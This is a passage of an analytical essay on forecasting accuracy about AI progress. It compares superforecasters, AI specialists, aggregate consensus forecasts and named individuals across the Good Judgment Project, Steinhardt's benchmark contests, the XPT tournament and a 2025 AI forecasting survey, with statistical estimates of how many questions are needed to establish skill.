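The superforecasters kept their lead too. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not regress to the mean as expected, two years in a row. According to a book by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's researchers, as cited in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second.

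The 70% is higher than the correlation alone would suggest. If scores in both years followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The project may have used a looser standard for keeping the title, or the superforecasters may have improved after joining the elite teams. A group chosen for high scores should normally score a little lower the next year, even if its members are skilled, so the fact that their scores didn't decline also suggests that something helped them.

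None of these figures compares individuals with the consensus. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the project's official forecasts gave more weight to people who did better on various measures, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It also reports that the best superforecasters scored about as well as these official forecasts, and that both scored close to someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time. Since the project's adjustments had improved the consensus, the best superforecasters may well have beaten a plain average of all the volunteers.

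### Effort, teams and choice of questions

Some of this lasting advantage may come from hard work. *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, an online discussion, accepts that they are but describes frequent updating as the biggest difference between them and everyone else. Mellers and colleagues also found that people who updated more often and spent longer on each question were more accurate. The study averaged the scores of all of a person's forecasts on a question, so someone who updated just before the deadline got credit for what she had learned since her first forecast.

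Whether a forecaster's accuracy comes from effort hardly matters to someone deciding whose forecasts to follow, because a forecaster who works hard every year will be more accurate every year. It matters more when the evidence comes from one kind of contest and the forecasts from another. For example, updating often doesn't help in a survey that people answer only once.

Teams are a more serious complication, because a team member's score partly reflects her colleagues' research. The project randomly assigned some people to teams of about 15, who shared news articles and argued about the evidence. It also trained some people in probability. Being in a team correlated with accuracy at 0.30, and training at 0.17. Squaring and adding these figures suggests that together they explain about 12% of the variation in people's average scores, so most of the lasting differences must have some other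 cause. Talent is harder to separate from teamwork among the superforecasters, because they all joined elite teams.

Participants could also choose their questions. Measuring scores against the average for each question removes the benefit of picking easy ones, but people can still gain by picking questions they know more about than others do. A comment headed *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* makes this distinction and adds that superforecasters received their group's median score on any question they skipped, so they had a reason to spend their time where they had an edge. Mellers and colleagues left these filled-in scores out of their analysis, so their results cover only the questions people chose to answer and could overstate how much better someone would be on a fixed list.

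### How many questions are enough?

The Good Judgment results allow a rough estimate of how long a record has to be. Take the spread of scores on a single question as one unit, and let v be the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between people. The rest is luck, which shrinks as people answer more questions. The expected correlation between average scores on two similar sets of n questions is then

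v / (v + (1 − v)/n)

If the reported 0.88 applies to the 121 questions that the average person attempted, the variance in skill, v, is about 0.057, and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The same model predicts a lasting gap of 0.53 between the best 100 and the worst 100 after 15 questions, close to the observed gap of 0.54.

With only ten questions, the expected correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.38. Most of the variation between people in a ten-question contest would be due to luck, even if they differed in skill as much as the Good Judgment volunteers did.

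The next table estimates how many independent questions it takes to confirm that someone is better than the average peer. The test gives a better forecaster an 80% chance of passing. If the person was named in advance, the test allows a 5% chance of passing by luck. If she was noticed only because she came top of 413, the test must be stricter, to keep the chance that anyone in the group passes by luck at 5%.

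| True lead over the average peer | Position among Good Judgment volunteers | Questions needed if named in advance | Questions needed if picked as the best of 413 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Better than about 66% | 620 | 2,000 |
| 0.24 | Better than about 84% | 110 | 350 |
| 0.50 | Better than about 98% | 25 | 80 |

Confirming a modest advantage therefore takes a hundred questions or more, and several hundred if nobody named the forecaster beforehand. Proving that she beats the consensus is likely to take even longer, because her lead over it is usually smaller.

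AI contests have supplied far fewer questions than this. The 2025 survey produced ten resolved forecasts. To pass the test on ten questions, a forecaster named in advance would need a true lead of about 0.8, and one picked as the best of 413 would need about 1.4. For comparison, the best of the 743 Good Judgment volunteers had a lead of 0.57. Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus AI Progress tournament covered 69 resolved questions, enough to confirm a lead of 0.3 for a forecaster named in advance or 0.54 for the best of 413. But these figures assume that the forecaster answered every question, and the number of forecasters varied widely between questions.

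Correlation makes the shortage worse. If luck on any two questions has a correlation of c, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With c at 0.1, the 69 tournament questions are worth about nine. More questions of the same kind barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/c, which here is ten. Questions from different years and on different subjects are more useful, since a lucky outlook is less likely to pay off on all of them.

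A short contest can show that skill differs within a group, even if it can't show who is more skilled. If the 413 survey respondents differed in skill as much as the Good Judgment volunteers, and the ten questions were independent, respondents' rankings on five questions would have a correlation of about 0.23 with their rankings on the other five, nearly five times the standard error. But in a single year, a shared outlook could produce the same correlation even without differences in skill.

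### A winner nobody could have named

In a recent experiment with AI models, one member beat its group. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested three small language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on forecasts of 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup: the winners of the 12 first-round groups and of the 32 knockout matches. The models forecast separately, then exchanged short messages in groups of three until they agreed on an answer. Four of these groups of models forecast each event.

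Discussion improved accuracy, with the average of the four group answers beating the average of the 12 separate forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. But Google's Gemini model alone was more accurate than the group answers, and about as accurate as the prices on the betting site Polymarket.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for Gemini's lead over the groups. Chance alone would give a model named in advance a lead that large about 1% of the time, and would give at least one of the three models such a lead at most about 3% of the time. Gemini probably was better at forecasting this tournament, but Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known this before it began, because the best model changed from one kind of task to another. Using the group forecast would not have required choosing a model in advance. Someone could now name Gemini before the next World Cup and see whether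 it beats the groups again.

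## Superforecasters against AI specialists

Superforecasters and AI specialists are the two obvious candidates for anyone choosing a forecaster before an AI contest begins. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. AI specialists know more about the subject, but few of them have any record as forecasters. Since 2021, researchers have collected forecasts of AI progress from both groups, and enough of the questions have resolved to compare them.

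### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. He later singled out two of them, MATH and MMLU, in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested whether AI systems could recognise actions in short videos and classify small images altered to fool them.

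The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. For each benchmark, they gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool was spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was only about $20 per person per question.

| | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
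|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the combined forecast's 90% confidence intervals. On MATH, AI systems had nearly reached the 52% score that the forecasters expected for 2025.

The size of the MATH error depended on when Google released the results of its Minerva model, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Google published them on 30 June, the day the question resolved. If it had waited until 1 July, the forecasters' estimate of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. Their forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

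Small prizes might explain some of the error, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, whose members used software without that limit. They forecast the best MATH score in 2026, four years further ahead, and gave only about a 25% chance that it would exceed 50.3%.

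Steinhardt thought at first that machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. No researchers had registered forecasts for 2022, so he relied on his own reactions and on conversations with colleagues. When he saw the Hypermind forecasts, he was surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed that most researchers expected even slower progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because AI systems were so far from solving it.

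A forecaster with no special knowledge of mathematics or language models could have found a reason to be less confident. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Generalists are usually good at this kind of research, looking up how quickly scores rose on other new benchmarks.

In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for the following June. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains that they came from a one-hour exercise in which his research group listed considerations, made forecasts, discussed them and revised them. This time he did well. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile.

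The Metaculus consensus on the same date was similar to Steinhardt's forecast but predicted slightly faster progress, and he judged that it had done a little better. A specialist who took the exercise seriously roughly matched the consensus on these two questions but did not beat it.

Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning. Their MATH forecast was good, with a fairly narrow range that contained the actual score. On MMLU, the actual score again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt, who followed the research closely, had warned that their MMLU forecast looked too low. In July, their median for the following year was 72.5%, but he calculated that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

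His reasoning had gaps despite his specialist knowledge. He had listed several ways in which MATH scores might improve, and most of them happened. But he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data, and he didn't consider that the next record-holding model might have less mathematical training than Minerva, as it did. These two mistakes pushed his forecast in opposite directions, so his accuracy on MATH may have been partly luck.

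### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contests had no separate group of domain experts, but the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease.

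Participants first forecast alone. They next joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they discussed the questions and could revise their answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and forecasting.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They used other incentives for the long-range questions, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), participants could also earn rewards for writing arguments that persuaded others and for correctly guessing what other people would forecast.

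Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the workload. The organisers told participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 main questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred a long argument about a few central disagreements.

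McCluskey also doubted that the experts on AI had much technical knowledge. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he writes that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had chosen people for their respectable publications on one of the risks. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so his impression may not hold for the rest. If it does, the XPT compared superforecasters with people who study the dangers of AI, and its results can't show how well the engineers who build AI systems would have done.

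### The experts' lead on AI

Steinhardt made an early comparison of the two groups in 2023, using their forecasts of 2024 scores on MATH and MMLU. The actual scores weren't known yet, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts instead. For each group, he took the score it gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded and compared that with the chance Metaculus gave. Metaculus gave a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' score on MATH and 50% on MMLU, compared with 15% and 30% for the AI experts' scores. Both groups looked too confident that progress would be slow, the superforecasters more so.

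Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. He judged Metaculus, Hypermind and himself by actual scores in 2023, but judged the XPT groups by another forecast.

The XPT groups rank in the same order when judged by real outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. QuALITY, the third benchmark, tests understanding of long passages.

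| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts, who were the smaller group, did better on all four outcomes. But both groups underestimated them, and even the experts thought each one less likely than not. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have given these outcomes about 17%, so the experts would also have beaten the combined forecast.

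Some of the specialists' advantage came from being up to date. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time their forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva's result and that the experts may have seen it in time. Superforecasters can fix that kind of mistake by reading more.

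Other information isn't public. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's post that he had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before its release. He chose not to forecast that question. Another participant with the same knowledge might have forecast it anyway, and would have appeared to be excellent at predicting AI progress.

The groups also interpreted the same history differently. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype of the kind that had disappointed before. That suspicion is a reasonable starting point for a generalist, since people have overpromised about AI for decades, but it led to poor forecasts in 2022, when AI had begun to improve faster than most people outside the field realised.

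The superforecasters were similarly cautious about spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but according to Astral Codex Ten, a 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Participants who gave low forecasts argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets and that better methods would make training cheaper. These arguments had some basis in the past, but they led to a forecast that was too low within about a year, if the leaked figure is right.

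The groups disagreed mostly about how soon AI systems would improve on the benchmarks. The institute's original report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores in 2030. For 2024, superforecasters expected lower scores than the specialists did.

### How the experts led on AI and tied overall

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, counting different dates and parts separately. The resolved questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all of them, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which the Forecasting Research Institute found was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell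 curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

The experts' lead on AI disappears in this total partly because the four AI outcomes are a small part of it. A rough calculation shows how easily other questions could cancel the lead. Treat each outcome in the table as the answer to a yes/no question. The superforecasters' average Brier score on the four is then 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, a large gap of 0.24. Spread over 38 questions, it comes to only 0.025 per question. The superforecasters could make up the whole difference by scoring about 0.028 better on each of the other 34. (The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, so these are not its own figures.)

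Climate technology was one subject on which the superforecasters came closer. Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more.

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

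On both AI and climate, the experts expected technology to improve faster than the superforecasters did, who were sceptical of bold claims for new technology. This helped the experts on AI but hurt them on climate. Neither attitude was better in general, so the overall result depended partly on the mix of AI and climate questions.

On many other questions, neither group had much chance to outperform the other. Astral Codex Ten observed that both groups reached similar answers when they could use a clear record of past events, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed most about things that had never happened.

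The tie is still an achievement for the superforecasters, because the questions were on the specialists' own subjects. Both groups also did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that difference probably comes from effort, because the tournament's participants spent months on the questions. The superforecasters, chosen for their record in geopolitics, forecast unfamiliar subjects about as well as professionals in those subjects, but they did not foresee how fast AI was improving.

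### How much four questions can prove

If the four AI outcomes were unrelated, they would be strong evidence for the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. Multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, which is 65 times as likely.

But the outcomes are closely related. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, all four questions depend on working with written text, and general improvements in language models raised scores on all of them. If a single surprise explains every result, the four questions provide little more evidence than one. In that case, the experts gave that surprise between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is modest evidence of better judgement. If the luck on the four questions has a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent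 to 1.6 independent questions under the formula given earlier.

The Olympiad question is also biased towards forecasters who expected fast progress. Participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if progress was fast. If AI systems had fallen short, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have earned no credit for their doubts. Another XPT question, on the year in which an AI would pass a version of the Turing test (where a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation), has the same bias. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2045. An early result would favour the experts, but nobody can show that they were too optimistic until 2045 has passed. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this bias.

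Evidence from before 2022 also suggests that forecasters may not always underestimate AI progress. An analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions from July 2021, which Prieto cites, found weak and inconclusive signs that the community had expected more progress than occurred. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* used the same finding to argue against changing one's views too much because of MATH and MMLU. The commenter wrote that those two benchmarks seemed more relevant than the average Metaculus question about AI, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier results.

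The XPT supports only the conclusion that, in 2022, specialists in AI or its risks predicted more accurately than superforecasters how quickly language models would improve over the next three years. The results can't establish whether the specialists understood the technology better or were just more optimistic, which happened to suit the period. The institute's LEAP panel has since asked both kinds of forecaster many more questions about AI.

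### Simple rules and the median forecast

The institute also compared the participants with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The no-change forecast assumes that the present value will persist, and trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and others concerned quantities that change slowly. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, a no-change forecast of 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0 when it doesn't happen, while a correct forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. The no-change forecast therefore wins 98% of the time, although the 2% forecast has a slightly better expected score, 0.0196 against 0.02. A contest has to include many such questions before the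 2% forecasts are likely to score better overall.

The rules did well even though they were poorly suited to AI benchmarks. A no-change forecast for MATH made in July 2022, when the best score was 50.3%, would have been 19 points too low within a year. Trend extrapolation is hard to apply to the same benchmark because forecasts made a few weeks apart would have been very different. In early June 2022, the best score was still about 7%, so the recent trend was nearly flat. A month later, the trend included a jump of more than 40 points.

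In the XPT, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining forecasts therefore improved accuracy far more than choosing which group to trust would have. But the median was no better than trend extrapolation, and the evidence that it beat the no-change forecast was weak.

If individual scores follow a bell curve, a lead of one standard deviation over the typical participant would put the median forecast ahead of about 84% of participants, and about 27 of the 169 would have beaten it. Some of those 27 may have been lucky, and the questions that resolve in 2030 will test whether they can beat the median again.

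### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that results on near-term questions would help settle disagreements about the distant future. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while domain experts put it at 3%. If the forecasters who were more accurate on near-term questions tended to favour one of these figures, that would be some reason to favour it too.

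Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about various long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a strong relationship would very likely have shown up. A weak one could have been missed, particularly because luck affects each person's score, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero.

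The accuracy scores also covered many subjects besides AI. How well someone forecasts hydrogen prices may have little to do with her judgement of AI, so the lack of a correlation doesn't rule out a link between accuracy on AI questions alone and beliefs about AI risk. The XPT had too few resolved AI questions to test that link well.

Such a test may reveal little, because the two sides differed less about the near future than about the distant one. If their predictions for the next few years are similar, the results can't show which side is right about 2100. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

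Faster progress also wouldn't resolve most of the disagreement about extinction. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave new estimates assuming that AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median risk of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' original 3%. A superforecaster could admit being wrong about MATH and the Olympiad without contradicting a belief that extinction is very unlikely. When the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their earlier views.

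### When both groups are wrong together

Superforecasters and experts sometimes agree about AI. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, collected forecasts from superforecasters and from specialists in biology and biosecurity on whether language models could help people cause an epidemic. Most participants in both groups expected that an AI system would first match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting after 2030, but tests done for the study suggested that an existing model had already done so.

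Unlike the XPT's errors about benchmarks, this error was about what AI systems could already do. A virologist may know how hard the laboratory problems are but not how well the latest model solves them. A superforecaster who looks for past results will find few on a new test. Both groups' dates were too late, so neither averaging them nor choosing the group with the better record could have corrected the mistake. Running the test on a current model would have been more useful than either.

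## The individuals who ranked highest in a 2025 survey

The XPT compared types of forecasters, but people who want guidance on AI usually follow individuals. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the main public test of named individuals, a survey about AI developments in 2025. Several well-known forecasters agreed to appear on its public leaderboard under their own names.

Some of them may also have brought in other entrants. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) names three researchers who shared their forecasts, Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, and says some of their followers may have taken the survey too. Anyone who saw those forecasts before answering could have copied them. Copying would pull the consensus towards the well-known forecasters' predictions, making it harder for them to beat, and would place the copiers near them on the leaderboard.

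### What the 421 respondents expected

Seven of the survey's eleven questions had numerical answers. Besides FrontierMath and Cybench, the benchmarks were RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution), SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) and OSWorld (routine computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document). The other two numerical questions were about the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls.

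| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
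| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The consensus forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. It was much further off on the two questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory, where the forecasts were about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern.

Respondents' ranges were better on average than the revenue figure suggests. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges in Epoch AI's data contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. However, fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a range, and those who did may have thought harder about the question than the rest.

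Two of the consensus forecast's largest errors came partly from out-of-date information in the survey. The starting revenue figure of $4.7bn included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4bn. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to $6.4bn gives $21.8bn, which would have removed about 40% of the error. The forecast growth was also too low, as revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. For Cybench, the survey gave the best existing score as 35%, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a 27-point rise, which from 45% would give 72% and halve the error.

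Anyone who knew the newer figures had an advantage on both questions. Knowing them is a form of expertise, but it is different from understanding how fast AI will improve, and the advantage disappears once the organisers supply correct figures.

The outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks two rival models might have scored higher if tested. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the consensus forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6 and would have reduced the error of any forecast above 70%.

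The remaining four questions asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models, as measured before it added safeguards.

| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes (disputed) | 0.490 |
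| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved | none |

On the three questions that Epoch AI counts as resolved, the consensus had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Leaving out the third risk, which the organisers had earlier said would resolve as ambiguous, improves the average to 0.141. With so few questions, whether the consensus did better than always answering 50% depends on whether that one is counted.

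### The leaderboard

Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, finished third, and Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, finished 14th. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project were also named. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly.

Their ranks look different after allowing for when they answered. The AI Futures Project gives its own staff's ranks among people who answered before or after OpenAI announced o3. The other two people's places can be worked out from these ranks if both organisations used the same version of the leaderboard. Only two early respondents finished above Larsen, and both also finished above Vollmer. Cotra answered on 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement, so she must be one of them. Everyone between Vollmer and Larsen, including Wildeford,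 must have answered after the announcement.

| | Rank among all 413 | Rank among people who answered at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | 1st or 2nd of 138 before o3 |
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 after o3 |
| Peter Wildeford | 14th | 12th of 275 after o3 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 after o3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 before o3 |

Kokotajlo gains the most from the adjustment. Forty people finished above him, but 33 of them answered after o3. Compared only with others who answered before o3, he moves from the top 10% to the top 6%. Eight of the top 41 people answered before o3, compared with about 14 if early and late respondents had been equally likely to rank that high.

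A forecaster can look more skilled just by answering later. Suppose two people both forecast FrontierMath by adding 20 points to the best score so far. The one who answers in early December says 22% and misses by 18.7 points. The one who answers in January says 44% and misses by 3.3, and does better only because OpenAI published a result in between.

Later news could also mislead respondents. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but it had allowed the model five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that result, because their question allowed only one attempt. Someone who started from 71.7% would have forecast too high a score for the end of the year, and the consensus forecast on that question was too high. The late respondents' overall advantage probably came mostly from FrontierMath, although neither organisation breaks the leaderboard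 down by question and date.

### What a high rank involved

Cotra placed third despite missing the year's biggest surprise, revenue. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she forecast $17bn, only $1bn above the median and far below the actual figure. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and somewhat too high on public concern. She did very well compared with other participants, but anyone who relied on her forecasts alone would still have been badly wrong about revenue.

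She first suspected that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which turned out to be close to $17bn. She then concluded that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. If so, her forecast was wrong because the baseline was outdated and she expected too little growth, and its near-perfect match with the year's total was a coincidence.

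The AI Futures Project's staff gained most of their advantage on two questions: Cybench, where progress was faster than the consensus expected, and public concern, which rose more slowly than expected. They did worst where they expected too much progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. Luck can easily produce strong results on two out of ten resolved questions.

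Kokotajlo's other public forecasts look less impressive than his rank among the early respondents. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate from the *AI 2027* scenario's quantitative predictions that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A forecaster can overestimate the pace of progress and still rank near the top if most other forecasters make larger errors.

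The list of named people is also incomplete and skewed towards high ranks. Respondents chose whether to share their names, and the two organisations that published ranks mostly mentioned people who had done well. Neither gives Greenblatt's rank, for example, although he had shared his forecasts. The five known ranks therefore can't show how prominent AI forecasters did in general.

Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Three of his colleagues still competed under rules he set. Nothing suggests that he favoured them, but an outside scorer would be better.

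### Where the consensus would have ranked

Neither Epoch AI nor the AI Futures Project says where the median forecast would have ranked on the leaderboard. Its rank matters more than any individual's, because anyone who could see the survey's results could have followed the median without having to guess who would do best. If the median would have finished second, following it would have been better than following even the third-placed forecaster.

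The average forecast could plausibly rank near the top or well down the list. Suppose everyone answers all seven numerical questions and is equally skilled. On each question, the forecasts form a bell curve around the consensus, and each person's distance from the consensus is independent of their distance on the other questions. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the forecasts, so that every question counts equally, and the person with the smallest total squared error ranks first.

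| Consensus misses each outcome by | People out of 413 who beat it by luck | Its approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0 | 1st |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 6 | 7th |
| 1 standard deviation | 51 | 52nd |

In the middle row, Cotra would have beaten the consensus, but Vollmer, Wildeford, Larsen and Kokotajlo would have lost to it. In the bottom row, all five would have beaten it, but so would dozens of people with no special ability. A published rank for the median would therefore show whether the leaders beat the consensus and, if they did, how impressive that was.

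The real rank also depends on the scoring formula, which neither organisation explains in its account of the results. Epoch AI reports only that scores ranged from about −6 to 2. That range suggests that, as in the Good Judgment Project, the worst forecasters were much further from average than the best.

The scoring formula matters because it determines which errors count as large. The consensus forecast for public concern was only 1.4 percentage points too high, compared with a 20-point error on Cybench. But it was 3.2 times the outcome, which made it the worst of the seven forecasts when measured as a ratio. The revenue forecast, by comparison, was too low by a factor of 1.9. Someone who forecast 5% for public concern would barely be penalized under a formula based on percentage points, but severely penalized under one based on ratios.

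Skipped questions raise a similar problem. The first question, about RE-Bench, had 380 answers, but only 317 people answered the one about revenue. If the formula averages over the questions a person answered, stopping early may have helped people's scores by letting them avoid the question on which most people did badly. If it adds up scores, the effect depends on how it treats unanswered questions.

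A fair comparison would also need two consensus forecasts. Cotra and Kokotajlo answered before most of the respondents and couldn't have used the later forecasts, so they should be compared with the median of the 138 early entries. That median was far too low on FrontierMath, which makes it much easier to beat than the pooled median. Vollmer, Wildeford and Larsen should be compared with the median of the later group.

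### Early and late expectations of human-level AI

People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025, but they weren't more accurate. On the benchmark questions, their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected such machines after 2030. Epoch AI gives a p-value of 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

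That result doesn't prove that the groups were equally good. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.09 in favour of the earlier-timeline group to 0.24 in favour of the later one, so the data are consistent with either a small advantage for people with earlier timelines or a modest one for people with later timelines.

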